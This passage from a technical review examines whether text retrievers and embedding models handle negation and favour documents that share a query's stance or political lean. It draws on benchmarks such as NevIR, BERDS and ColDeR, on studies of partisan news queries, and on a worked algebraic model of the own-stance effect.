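The retrievers did worse than chance because they tended to rank the same document first for both queries, which always fails. Weller and colleagues found that the vectors of the two documents were nearly identical. If one document had a slight advantage for an unrelated reason, adding "not" to the query seldom overcame it.

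Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer systems. The table shows the lowest and highest scores.

| Type of system | Models in the 2023 study | Models added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retrievers | 7–11% | 7–39% |
| Cross-encoder rerankers | 22–51% | 32–65% |
| Language models that rerank a list | Not tested | 11–77% |

Most of the newer dense retrievers were still below chance, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large at 22.6%. The exception was GritLM-7B, a model trained to both produce embeddings and generate text, at 39.0%. Using OpenAI's o3-mini to rerank the two documents gave the best result, 77.3%. Systems that process a query and document together have a clear advantage here.

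Training on NevIR's own examples raised one dense retriever's NevIR score from 11% to about 50%, but made its ordinary search results much worse. Van den Elsen and colleagues reduced this damage by using performance on both NevIR and ordinary search to decide when to stop training. They also tested whether training on NevIR helped with queries that exclude something, such as one asking which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands. It did not help the dense retriever, and training on exclusion queries did not improve its NevIR score either. Only the cross-encoder improved on both NevIR and exclusion queries after training on just one.

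A good NevIR score does not guarantee good search, because the test compares only two documents at a time, while a real search has to find the right document among many. *Preference Is Not Position* (2026) therefore measures both which of the two passages a system ranks higher and where the right one ranks in a larger pool of candidates.

### Information that the similarity score underuses

A low score on NevIR could mean that the encoder discards negation, or that it records negation in the vector but negation barely affects the similarity score. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) provides evidence for the second explanation.

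Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and added a negated version of one sentence in each pair. Eight general-purpose encoders then scored the original sentence against both its partner and its negation. The partner scored higher than the negation 77% of the time when people had rated it nearly equivalent to the original, and about half the time when they had rated it roughly equivalent. When the partner was on a different topic, the negation scored higher 99% of the time. Negating a sentence therefore reduced its similarity to the original about as much as changing some of its details.

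People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as almost equivalent to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". One encoder gave those two sentences a similarity of 0.82, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.94.

Cao then multiplied each entry in the encoders' vectors by a weight, without changing the encoders themselves. Entries that had helped separate paraphrases from negations in a set of examples received larger weights. On a harder test, which mixes negations with antonyms, the encoders had to pick the correct paraphrase from three options. With weights learned from only 200 examples, their average accuracy rose from 59% to 74%. Changing the weights cannot add information to a vector, so the vectors already contained much of the information needed to pick the paraphrase.

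*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that match text with images. It subtracts the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" for a range of concepts. The differences point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, so these models represent "not" fairly consistently, and the failure comes from how the similarity score uses the vectors.

### Why negation is not the same as stance

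Whether a sentence contains a negation is separate from which side it takes. "Nuclear energy is not good" and "nuclear energy is a costly mistake" both oppose nuclear energy, but only the first contains a negation. "Nuclear energy is not dangerous" also contains a negation, but it defends nuclear energy. NevIR's passages about nickel contain negation but express no opinion. Neither of the two Kialo arguments about surrender contains the word "not", and a reader needs some knowledge of the war to see that they conflict.

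An encoder can therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Ghafouri and colleagues found that all-mpnet-base-v2 could not separate the sides on Kialo, but it did much better on a dataset of plain contradictions. Even before any stance training, the KL divergence between contradictory sentence pairs and pairs in which one sentence followed from the other was 3.5 on that dataset. The same encoder scored 8% on NevIR.

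Positive or negative tone is also an unreliable guide to stance. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) examines tweets that annotators had labeled for both. Only about 35% of the tweets in favor of their subject had a positive tone. Of the tweets about atheism, 60% had a positive tone, but 63% opposed it. An encoder that grouped texts by tone would put many of these tweets with tweets that take the opposite stance.

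NevIR and Cao's tests show that similarity scores can change little when a text's meaning is reversed. They do not measure how a retriever treats opinions or show whether the changes that do occur would favor documents that agree with the query.

### The condition for favoring the query's side

Whether a retriever favors the query's side depends on the small differences between opposing texts. Suppose there are two queries, q₊ ("nuclear energy is good") and q₋ ("nuclear energy is bad"), and two documents, d₊ (in favor) and d₋ (against). The documents match in topic, length and quality, and the retriever scores them by dot product.

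For the favorable query, the favorable document leads the other by q₊·d₊ − q₊·d₋, which equals q₊·(d₊ − d₋). For the unfavorable query, its lead is q₋·(d₊ − d₋). The own-stance effect is the difference between these two leads:

own-stance effect = (q₊ − q₋)·(d₊ − d₋)

The fixed preference is their average:

fixed preference = ½ (q₊ + q₋)·(d₊ − d₋)

These correspond to the gap and the average that Tang and colleagues compute from lists of results, but they apply to individual documents' scores.

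q₊ − q₋ is the change in the query's vector when the searcher switches sides. Both queries are about nuclear energy, so whatever represents the topic mostly cancels out. *CG-Probes* (2026) uses the same subtraction on pairs of texts about one topic, then averages over many pairs to find the direction that distinguishes the texts in each pair. d₊ − d₋ is the corresponding change between the documents. If the two changes point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and each query raises the documents on its own side. If they are at right angles, reversing the query doesn't change which document ranks higher. A negative product would mean the retriever favors documents that disagree with the query.

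In the sum q₊ + q₋, the opposing opinions mostly cancel out and the topic remains. The fixed preference therefore measures how much better the encoder matches the favorable document to the topic than the unfavorable one. If the queries are questions ("Is nuclear energy good?" and "Is nuclear energy bad?") instead of statements, the first formula measures an affirmation preference. Both formulas can be written as four separate scores, without embeddings, so researchers can apply the same test to BM25 or a reranker.

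The closeness of opposing statements limits how large the own-stance effect can be. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so a cosine of 0.87, as in Blair and colleagues' example, gives a distance of 0.51. If the opposing queries are this close to each other, and the opposing documents are too, the effect can be at most 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26. Moving them closer lowers this limit but does not change the sign of the effect, so even a very small effect can consistently favor the query's side.

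The same algebra explains how a system can do worse than chance on NevIR and still respond to the query in the right direction. The lead of d₊ is the fixed preference plus half the own-stance effect for q₊, and the fixed preference minus half the own-stance effect for q₋. The system ranks the right document first for both queries only if half the own-stance effect is larger than the absolute value of the fixed preference. If half the effect is positive but smaller than that, the same document ranks first for both queries and the system gets no credit.

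For a negated query, *NSFL* (2026) doubles the document's score and subtracts its score for the query without the negation. This leaves the fixed preference unchanged and triples the contribution of the difference between the queries. Accuracy on NevIR's pairs rose by 19 to 25 percentage points, which suggests that the difference usually pointed the right way. But it sometimes points the wrong way. Weller and colleagues found that the RocketQA dense retriever ranked the documents backward for both queries in about 20% of pairs, more often than it ranked them correctly for both.

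### A worked example

Suppose an encoder represents topic and stance in perpendicular directions. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. The query "nuclear energy is good" has a topic component of 0.90 and a stance component of +0.10. The opposite query has the same topic component but a stance component of −0.10. Each document has a stance component of +0.05 or −0.05. The rest of each document's vector is perpendicular to the rest of each query's, so it adds nothing to the scores.

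| Document | Topic | Stance | Score for "good" | Score for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favor, on topic | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.725 | 0.715 |
| Against, on topic | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| In favor, less on topic | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.635 | 0.625 |

The agreeing document scores 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.725. The opposing document has the same topic score of 0.72 but loses 0.005 for its stance, for a total of 0.715. The own-stance effect is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, and the fixed preference is zero.

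Topic matters far more than stance here. For the query "nuclear energy is good", the on-topic article against nuclear energy ranks well above the favorable article that is less on topic. Stance decides the order only when two documents are nearly tied on topic. An opposing document with a topic component above about 0.811 would rank above the agreeing document, whose topic component is 0.80.

If the favorable on-topic document had a topic component of 0.82 instead, it would win for both queries, by 0.028 for "good" and 0.008 for "bad". The own-stance effect would still be 0.02, but anyone who looked only at which document came first would miss it because of the fixed preference of 0.018 for the favorable document.

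### How a small effect can tilt a list

A search of a large collection produces many near ties. Suppose 1,000 articles discuss nuclear energy, with half on each side. Their topic components follow a bell curve with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and everything else is as in the example. If we pick one article from each side at random, the one that agrees with the query scores higher only 56% of the time, so the score is a weak indicator of which side an article is on.

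The top of the list is more lopsided, with about 64% of the top ten results agreeing with the query on average. Each agreeing article gets only a small boost, but few articles score near the top, so the boost has a large effect on which ones reach the top ten. If the topic components varied twice as much, the agreeing share of the top ten would fall to about 57%. The preference for agreeing documents should therefore be strongest in collections where many documents fit the topic about equally well.

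This helps explain how Ghafouri and colleagues' original encoder could return different parties' tweets for opposite slogans even though it could barely separate the sides on Kialo. But the effect of selection probably isn't enough by itself. If the KL divergence of 0.004 came entirely from a small boost to agreeing texts, then by the same calculation only about 56% of the top 1% would be on the query's side. The difference in vocabulary between "healthcare" and "murder" likely accounts for much of the rest.

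### What the simple picture leaves out

No single direction in embedding space represents stance on every topic. Someone who supports nuclear energy and someone who supports a ban on abortion are both "in favor", but they may have little else in common. *TATA* (2023), a paper on training models to detect stance, notes that a passage's stance often depends heavily on the topic, so detectors have trouble with topics they were not trained on.

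Blair and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They left sentence-T5-XL unchanged but used participants' votes to learn a separate projection of its vectors for each of 11 datasets. A projection keeps some directions in the vectors and discards the rest. Distances in the projected space identified the preferred statement 78% of the time, compared with 65% for ordinary cosine similarity. On the difficult rewrites, accuracy reached 81%. As with negation, the original vectors already contained much of the relevant information. Accuracy kept improving until the projection had about 20 dimensions, so a single scale from "for" to "against" did not capture the differences between people's views.

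If stance has several directions, the query and the document may express the same side along different directions. For example, one person might support nuclear energy because it emits little carbon, and another because it reduces dependence on imported gas. The own-stance effect could then be large for some documents on the query's side and near zero for others, so a test with one topic or a few documents could easily give the wrong impression.

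The example also assumed that everything apart from topic and stance is unrelated to the side a text takes, but real opponents use different words, cite different facts and write in different styles. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2022), in *One Word, Two Sides*, found small traces of stance even in the vectors that the language model BERT gave to single words. They asked, for example, whether "animal" has a different vector when the writer wants to abolish zoos.

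Wording can therefore produce agreement without any representation of opinion. On the deliberation platforms, Blair and colleagues sorted statements into five groups by their similarity to what a participant had written. Participants approved of statements in the closest group 15 to 20 percentage points more often than statements in the most distant one. Most of the encoders failed badly once the wording pointed the other way, so the team concluded that this pattern came almost entirely from wording and style that correlated with people's views. A retriever that relied on wording in this way would still have an own-stance preference by the formula above, since q₊ − q₋ includes every difference between the queries, not just opinion. But because the preference would come from wording, a searcher might remove it by rewriting the query in the other side's vocabulary while keeping the same opinion.

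Topic and stance can also be hard to separate. "Nuclear energy is dangerous" is an opinion about nuclear energy, but it narrows the topic to safety. Reports of accidents will match it well, and so will an article on why modern reactors are safe. An article arguing that nuclear energy provides cheap electricity may rank far below both, even though it supports nuclear energy as strongly as the article on safety does.

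## Do retrievers return documents that agree with the query?

We can't determine from geometry alone whether a retriever's small preferences favor the query's side, but two studies have measured this on real document collections. Chen and Choi determined whether each retrieved passage supported or opposed a claim, while Tang and colleagues counted articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets. Both found that when the query switches sides, the results shift toward the new side.

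### Contested questions and an automatic judge

Chen and Choi built a benchmark called BERDS from 3,208 questions that people disagree about, such as "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?" Each question comes with two or more perspectives, short statements that answer it differently. About a third of the questions come from Kialo, another third from US opinion surveys and the rest from ArguAna, a dataset of opposing arguments. GPT-4 wrote most of the perspectives and many of the questions. Chen and Choi checked 60 examples by hand and found minor errors in two.

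They searched Wikipedia, Sphere (a snapshot of the web with 906 million passages), and a small collection they assembled for each question from Google's top 100 results.

To label the results, Chen and Choi trained a language model, Mistral-7B, to judge whether a passage supports a given perspective, using 3,000 examples that GPT-4 had labeled. On 542 examples that the researchers labeled themselves, the model was right 87.6% of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored 83.2%, because only 16.8% of the passages supported the perspective. F1 is more informative here because it falls when a model either misses supporting passages or reports false ones. The model's F1 was 62.2 out of 100, almost as high as a human's. People often disagree on this task, so a second person's labels scored only 65.8 against the first person's.

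BERDS depends heavily on this judge. *MULTI3IR* (2026), a newer benchmark, reuses only the ArguAna questions from BERDS because the others have no documents labeled by perspective.

Even the best retriever's top five results covered every perspective for only about 40% of the questions. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 results of several retrievers, the passages from Sphere, a web snapshot, covered every perspective for 89% of the questions, compared with 63% for Wikipedia. Sphere usually contained the missing perspectives, but the retrievers ranked them too low.

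These retrievers are now old. Besides BM25, Chen and Choi tested DPR (Karpukhin and colleagues, 2020), Contriever (2022) and TART (2023), a cross-encoder that reranked Contriever's results. They also measured the coverage of NV-Embed-v2, which led a public ranking of embedding models in October 2024.

### Yes-or-no questions

Chen and Choi tested whether retrievers favor supporting perspectives, using the questions with one supporting and one opposing perspective. They recorded whether the top five results covered both sides, one side or neither. BM25, DPR, Contriever and TART all returned only the supporting side significantly more often than only the opposing side.

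An affirmation preference would produce this result, but Chen and Choi did not reverse the questions, so other explanations are possible. The collections may contain more documents that support the claims as worded. The judge may also detect support more easily than denial. Many opposing perspectives just add "not" to the supporting one, such as the statement that more choice does not lead to unhappiness and stress. A passage that describes people enjoying their choices may never state this explicitly. Gezici and colleagues found no clear affirmation preference in Google or Bing, although those search engines use many signals besides similarity.

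### Statements on opposite sides

Chen and Choi's test for own-stance preference is more convincing, because it reverses the query. They searched Wikipedia with the supporting perspective as the query and then with the opposing one, and calculated how far the top five results leaned toward support:

Δ = (p − n) / p

Here p is the percentage of retrieved documents that contain the supporting perspective, and n is the percentage that contain the opposing one. For every retriever, the supporting query raised Δ and the opposing query lowered it. The web collections showed the same pattern except with DPR, which found few relevant passages in Sphere. Neither extra support in Wikipedia nor a judge that detects support more easily explains the change, because either would affect both searches.

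The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the formula divides by p instead of by the total. Three supporting documents and one opposing document give a Δ of 0.67, but one supporting document and three opposing ones give −2. Δ equals 1 − n/p, so it rises whenever supporting documents become more common relative to opposing ones. The direction of a change is therefore meaningful, but a change of 0.5 does not represent the same shift everywhere on the scale.

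BM25 changed direction too, and it can only have responded to words. The ChatGPT question cannot have contributed to this result, because "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" and "ChatGPT will do more good than harm" contain the same words and BM25 ignores word order. The effect must come from questions whose perspectives use different words, even if the only difference is a "not".

Shared wording might also have exaggerated the effect. A passage that repeats a statement's words is easy to retrieve with that statement, and the judge might misclassify the passage as supporting the statement because of the repetition. Chen and Choi instructed GPT-4, whose labels trained the judge, to beware of superficial overlap, but they do not report how often the judge made this error.

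### News queries matched by story and angle

Haak and Schaer (2023) wrote in *Qbias* that it was still an open question whether biased queries lead to biased search results. To help researchers answer it, they collected 21,747 articles from AllSides, a news aggregator that groups coverage of a story by left-leaning, center and right-leaning outlets. Tang and colleagues used this collection for their experiments in 2026. Because it has 10,273 left-leaning articles and only 7,222 right-leaning ones, they kept the stories with equal numbers of each, which left about 17,000 articles.

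For 1,000 of these stories, the team gave the center article to GPT-5 mini and had it identify the angles, or frames, in the coverage, such as economics, fairness or security. For each frame, the model wrote one query that a left-leaning reader might type and one that a right-leaning reader might. This produced 3,723 query pairs.

One story was about a proposal to raise the US federal minimum wage to $10.10 an hour. Under the fairness frame, the left-leaning query asks whether the raise is a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning query asks whether it would distribute job losses unfairly. Without the frames, the model might have written a left-leaning query about fairness and a right-leaning query about the cost to businesses. A difference in the results could then have come from the change of subject.

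The team confirmed that the matching worked. In all five dense retrievers, the two queries in a pair were closer together on average than left-leaning and right-leaning queries about the same story with different frames. The average cosine similarity within pairs ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across retrievers.

Tang and colleagues ran the queries through BM25 and five dense retrievers. The dense retrievers were newer than most of those in BERDS and included OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The researchers measured the lean of each query's top k results as (R − L) / k, where R and L are the numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning articles. Center articles count only toward k. The gap for a pair of queries is the lean of the right-leaning query's results minus that of the left-leaning query's results.

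The team removed the center article that each pair of queries was based on and kept a pair only if both queries found another article about the same story. Between 1,416 and 2,663 pairs passed this test, depending on the retriever, so small differences between retrievers mean little.

All six retrievers had a positive gap in their top ten results. The gap ranged from 0.023 for Qwen3 and Octen-Embedding-8B to 0.045 for OpenAI's model, and BM25's was nearly as large at 0.043. None of the gaps is plausibly due to chance. The preference also appeared in the top 5, 20, 50 and 100 results.

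### One article in every four to nine pairs

Suppose one left-leaning article in a list of ten gives way to a right-leaning one. R rises by one and L falls by one, so the lean changes by 2/10, or 0.2. We can use this to convert the gaps into articles:

- **Smallest gap:** 0.023 / 0.2 = 0.115 articles per pair, or one article in about 8.7 pairs.
- **Largest gap:** 0.045 / 0.2 = 0.225 articles per pair, or one article in about 4.4 pairs.

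On average, switching a query from left to right exchanges one article out of ten in roughly every four to nine pairs. If every result leaned left or right and the two sides were otherwise balanced, between 50.6% and 51.1% of the results would be on the query's side, compared with 64% in the previous section's invented example of 1,000 nuclear energy articles. Tang and colleagues do not report whether most pairs shift a little or a few shift a lot.

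Sparacino and colleagues found that encoders mostly match topics and largely ignore stance, so we would expect a small gap. The experiment's design also excludes many of the ways partisan searches differ. The queries in a pair share a story and a frame, and they are long, with a median of almost 140 characters. Much of each query consists of facts that both sides mention, such as the $10.10 wage, so the opinion has less influence than it would in a query like "nuclear energy is good".

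Cruder queries can produce much larger effects, such as the gap of 0.87 between Ghafouri and colleagues' two abortion slogans. Tang and colleagues' figures are therefore a better measure of the effect of political slant in otherwise similar questions than of the total difference between what liberals and conservatives would find.

### Questions from Reddit

The team took queries written by people from two Reddit forums, r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. People of any political view can ask questions in either forum, so the team used two language models to infer each poster's politics from the body of the post. It kept 1,327 liberal and 1,225 conservative questions on which the models agreed, and used only the post titles as queries.

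Nobody wrote these questions for the news collection, so most of the articles the retrievers returned were off topic. Two other language models judged whether each article would help the person reach an answer. The team then measured the lean of the articles both models accepted, dividing by the number of accepted articles instead of by ten.

| Retriever | Articles accepted by both judges | Gap in all top ten results | Gap in accepted articles |
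|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 10.7% | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.0% | 0.025 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 5.9% | 0.033 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 12.4% | 0.048 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 14.3% | 0.056 | 0.136 |
| BM25 | 3.5% | 0.009 | 0.195 |

The gaps in the last column are much larger than those for the paired queries, but they come from shorter lists. When a list had any accepted articles, it typically had two. Exchanging one of two articles changes the lean by 2/2, or 1, instead of 0.2. By this rough conversion, gaps of 0.069 to 0.195 amount to one exchanged article for every 5 to 15 comparisons, which is no more than in the paired experiment.

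BM25 had no clear gap across all its results, but it had the largest gap among accepted articles. The conversational wording of a Reddit question can match articles about unrelated stories, and such articles made up most of BM25's results. If those articles had no consistent lean, they would dilute the gap from 0.195 to about 3.5% of that, or 0.007, which is close to the 0.009 the team measured. Dilution was less of a problem in the paired experiment because GPT-5 mini had based its queries on articles about the same stories, so the queries and articles shared many specific terms.

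The filter may also have added to the gap. The judges decided whether an article would help the person who asked, and they may have found articles that agreed with the question more helpful. Tang and colleagues found that the two judges agreed with each other about equally often on liberal and conservative questions, but this would not reveal a bias both judges shared. The concern is greatest for BM25, whose gap appeared only after filtering and is based on just 512 questions. All five dense retrievers already had a statistically significant gap before filtering.

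The dilution calculation gives a different result for the dense retrievers. For OpenAI's model, dilution would predict a gap of about 0.019 (14.3% of 0.136), but the gap across all its results was 0.056. Much of that gap therefore seems to come from articles that at least one judge rejected. Tang and colleagues describe off-topic articles as having no consistent lean, which fits BM25 but apparently not the dense retrievers. Some of the apparent lean may reflect differences in topic, since the team could not match the liberal questions with the conservative ones.

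### Does vocabulary account for the gap?

The gaps could come entirely from the different words in left-leaning and right-leaning queries. To test this, Tang and colleagues gave each word a score based on how much more often one side's queries used it. They added up the scores of the words in each query and fitted an equation to the pairs:

gap = α + β × (right query's word score − left query's word score) + error

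The slope β is how much the gap changes for each unit of difference in vocabulary. The constant α is the gap we would expect if the two queries had equally partisan vocabulary. If these scores explained the whole effect, α would be zero. The team used a similar equation for the unpaired Reddit questions.

| Retriever | Paired queries: before → after adjustment | Reddit, accepted articles: before → after adjustment |
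|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 → 0.027 | 0.109 → 0.020 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 → 0.031 | 0.069 → 0.017 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 → 0.025 | 0.186 → 0.148 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 → 0.018 | 0.103 → 0.061 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 → 0.029 | 0.136 → 0.106 |
| BM25 | 0.043 → 0.038 | 0.195 → 0.138 |

On the paired queries, every retriever's gap remained statistically significant after the adjustment for vocabulary. Tang and colleagues conclude that surface vocabulary alone does not explain the effect. But the result for BM25 undermines this conclusion. BM25 only matches words, so a complete adjustment for vocabulary should have removed its gap, yet 88% of the gap remained.

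The likely reason is that the word score measures how partisan a query's vocabulary is overall, while search results depend on which words appear in which articles. Two queries can have the same score and still match different articles. If the adjustment misses most of the effect of wording in BM25, it could also miss it in dense retrievers, which are sensitive to wording too. Fayyaz and colleagues found that dense retrievers have a literal bias, meaning they prefer documents that repeat the query's exact words.

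The adjustment made more difference on Reddit. Among accepted articles, only Llama-Nemotron and OpenAI's model still had a statistically significant gap. With all of the top 20 results included, Octen did too. The gaps for BGE-large and Qwen3 were not distinguishable from zero in either analysis. The adjustment may have removed too much here, because people express opinions through their vocabulary. For example, using the term "illegal aliens" reveals something about a person's views on immigration.

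The unfiltered Reddit results provide better evidence that dense retrievers do not need exact word matches. The dense retrievers had a clear gap across their full top ten and BM25 did not, so they must have used something that BM25 does not. That could be opinion, but could also be synonyms and other related words.

### Reading the query's side from its vector

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the embeddings contain information about a query's political side. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a query was left-leaning or right-leaning from the numbers at each layer of the four dense retrievers whose internal workings are public. The probes reached an F1 of about 85%, compared with roughly 50% for random guessing.

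A probe could succeed just by recognizing partisan words, so the team compared each layer with the retriever's input layer, which represents the pieces of the text without their context. In most layers of three retrievers, the probe predicted the side better than it did from the input layer. The exception, BGE-large, showed no such improvement on the political queries, yet the vocabulary adjustment did not change its gap on the paired queries. This again suggests that a gap can remain after the adjustment and still come from words.

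The team calls the probe results a prerequisite for an effect beyond vocabulary, but not proof of one, because the document vectors would also have to differ in a similar direction. The probes could predict the side of most queries, yet only about 51% of the results agreed with the query. As with negation, the vectors contain much more information than the similarity score uses. Some of that information may be about how GPT-5 mini writes when it imitates a conservative, which the probes may have learned to recognize.

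### Bias or relevance?

Retrievers may return articles that agree with an opinionated query because those articles answer it better. In the minimum wage example, one right-leaning query is about what the increase would cost small businesses, while the left-leaning query paired with it is about how the increase would benefit low-income workers. GPT-5 mini was told to keep both queries on the same subtopic, but these two call for different information. If right-leaning outlets write more about costs, a retriever that matched only subject matter would still return more of their articles for the right-leaning query.

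Tang and colleagues accept that similarity search should respond to such cues to some extent, but reply that this does not show which retrievers respond or how strongly, and that it assumes people need documents that match their politics. They are concerned that a system might systematically confirm what people already believe, not that it tailors results at all. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) goes further and argues that when a query contains the user's own bias, similarity is a poor measure of how well a document supports a decision. It compares retrieval in such cases to an echo chamber.

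The disagreement is partly about what relevance means. If a relevant document is one that provides what the query asks for, an article about costs is the right result for a question about costs. If it is one that helps the searcher reach a sound conclusion, an article that disputes the projected costs may be more valuable. For some queries, though, both definitions lead to the same judgment. The question of whether a higher minimum wage is fair has two possible answers, and good arguments for either are equally relevant, so a retriever that favors one side is biased under both definitions.

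A second analysis of the paired queries used two language models as relevance filters. They judged only whether each article was about the same story or issue as the query, regardless of the side it took. Among the articles that both models accepted, every retriever still had a gap of between 0.06 and 0.09, so the retrievers were not just replacing on-topic articles with off-topic ones. But the yes-or-no judgments don't measure whether the agreeing articles fit the query slightly better.

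On Reddit, relevance is a weaker explanation for the dense retrievers' gap, because much of that gap seems to come from articles that failed the relevance test. The unmatched topics could still explain it.

A stronger test would have people grade how well each article answers the query, without knowing who published it, and then look for a gap among articles with equal grades. Adding neutral queries to the comparison could also show whether both sides' queries shift the results or only one side's do. GPT-5 mini wrote a neutral query for every frame, but Tang and colleagues did not use these queries in their comparison.

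### Queries written by a language model

GPT-5 mini may not write the way real partisans do. It was told to write what a left-leaning or right-leaning reader would type, which invites stereotypes. Language models can also exaggerate the connection between opinions and political labels. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared how models and human experts rated the politics of news articles. The sentiment an article expressed toward partisan topics influenced the ratings of models without special training two to three times as much as the experts' ratings. Those models were labeling articles, not writing queries, but if GPT-5 mini has a similar tendency, its queries would be too partisan and the gap too large.

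Tang and colleagues respond by pointing to the Reddit questions. They acknowledge that the model may have written the two sides in different styles, and that matching the frames would not remove this difference. They say that neither dataset is decisive and that they rely on the agreement between the two. This is a reasonable defense of the direction of the effect, because the paired queries rule out large differences in topic and the Reddit questions were written by people.

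The Reddit questions are less helpful for estimating the size of the effect, because language models chose which ones to include, and requiring two models to agree favors authors whose politics are obvious. The typical searcher may reveal less about their politics, since Leung and Urminsky found that most of the search terms people choose for themselves are neutral.

### An outlet's politics and an article's stance

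Tang and colleagues counted articles by political lean, which is not the same as an article's stance on a claim. AllSides uses its ratings of news outlets to represent the different sides of a story, and some of its roundups consist entirely of news reports. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, found that only 3.11% of 34,737 AllSides articles had a different label from their outlet. But a report in a left-leaning newspaper may take no side on raising the minimum wage, or it may open with the projected job losses. According to *Political Ideology and Polarization of Policy Positions* (2021), articles' positions on different kinds of policy often diverge from their outlet's declared ideology and can vary within a single article.

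The labels still contain some information about opinions. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) reports that AllSides' ratings are generally consistent with ChatGPT's scores for the slant of individual articles. Chatterjee found that favorable coverage of Donald Trump or the Republican Party shifted the human experts' labels to the right, and favorable coverage of Barack Obama or the Democratic Party shifted them to the left. But there was no clear effect for the three largest topics (elections, politics and presidential elections).

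Imprecise labels could hide part of a real preference for agreement. Suppose 75% of articles from left-leaning outlets take the left's side of a claim and 25% take the right's, with the reverse for right-leaning outlets. If a retriever responds only to stance, a gap of 0.09 in stance would appear as only 0.045 in political lean. A gap in political lean could also appear without any preference for stance if the retriever matched a query to the vocabulary or typical concerns of outlets on one side. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are coarse and may contain errors, and they present their results as evidence that retrievers are sensitive to political signals.

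Chen and Choi's test is better evidence about stance, because their judge compared each passage with a specific claim. Tang and colleagues' main result on the paired queries does not depend on an automatic judge, so it can't be the result of a judge mistaking shared wording for agreement. Together, the two studies make it likely that both older and newer retrievers favor documents that share the query's stance, though this preference may come largely from vocabulary. The best estimate of its size still comes from results on political lean. Neither study measured, for current retrievers, how many more of the returned documents support a claim when the query supports it.

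## How training could create a preference for agreement

Retrievers slightly favor documents on the query's side, but it is unclear why. The preference might be inherent in comparing words or vectors, or retrievers might learn it from their training examples. No published study appears to have traced an own-stance preference to training data. Tang and colleagues adjusted for partisan vocabulary but did not vary how the retrievers were trained. The experiments below concern other biases, such as a preference for short documents or machine-written text. They show how retrievers pick up unintended preferences, which helps predict how training would affect a preference for agreement.

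A preference for agreement must come from what the encoder has learned to represent. Vector similarity alone does not favor agreement, because the sign of the own-stance effect depends on where the encoder puts the texts. One possible source of the preference is the words themselves.

### Matching words instead of answers

Fayyaz and colleagues built a benchmark, ColDeR, to measure which features of a document raise its score. They took 250 facts that annotators had marked in Wikipedia articles, turned each into a question, and wrote two versions of a document for each question. In the four tests below, both versions contained the answer.

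| Feature | Version that scored higher | Version that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Literal match | Spells the name as the query does | Uses another form of the name |
| Repetition | Mentions the name in extra sentences | Mentions the name once |
| Position | Gives the answer in the first sentence | Gives the answer later |
| Brevity | Contains only the sentence with the answer | Adds the rest of the article |

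For the question "When was Seyhun born?", for example, a document that used the name "Seyhun" scored higher than the same document with the name "Houshang Seyhoun". Brevity, literal matching and position had the most consistent effects.

A fifth test compared a document that contained the answer with one that did not. The Dragon retrievers, which learn from labeled search data, usually scored the document with the answer higher. Contriever, which learns from unlabeled text, tended to score it lower. But training on labeled data did not remove the other biases, and two of the retrievers trained this way had the strongest preference for answers at the start of a document. In the combined test described earlier, these biases outweighed the presence of the answer in more than 90% of cases.

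Literal matching can produce agreement when the two sides of a debate use different words. In the United States, opponents of the estate tax often call it the "death tax". Suppose 80% of the articles that use "death tax" oppose the tax, compared with 40% of those that use "estate tax". A retriever that matched only these terms would return twice as large a share of opposing articles for "death tax" as for "estate tax", even though it had no representation of opinion. The effect would be stronger if the retriever also counted repetitions, because campaigners tend to repeat their slogans.

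This explanation is limited because critics quote the slogans they reject, so a rebuttal can match a slogan as well as an endorsement does. Opposing queries like "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad" also share nearly all their words, so literal matching can do little to distinguish them.

### Favoring the answer the model predicts

A dense retriever usually starts out as a language model, which has already learned many facts by predicting words. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether this knowledge affects search. One of their questions asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy. The team attached the original language model's word-prediction layer to the trained retriever and compared two ways of completing "Mukul Roy is a citizen of":

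x = log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria)

A larger x means the model favors India more strongly. The team then gave the retriever the question and two passages, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". A retriever that looked only for a statement about Roy's citizenship should not favor either passage.

In a harder test, the passage about India was "Mukul Roy died in India", which does not answer the question. The passage about Bulgaria still stated a citizenship, so a retriever that favored passages answering the question should have chosen it. The table shows how often each retriever preferred the passage with the predicted answer. Each figure comes from 1,000 examples where the model scored the real answer as more likely than the alternative.

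| Retriever | Both passages state the right relation | Passage with the predicted answer states the wrong relation |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Spider | 66.9% | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 75.0% | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 75.5% | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
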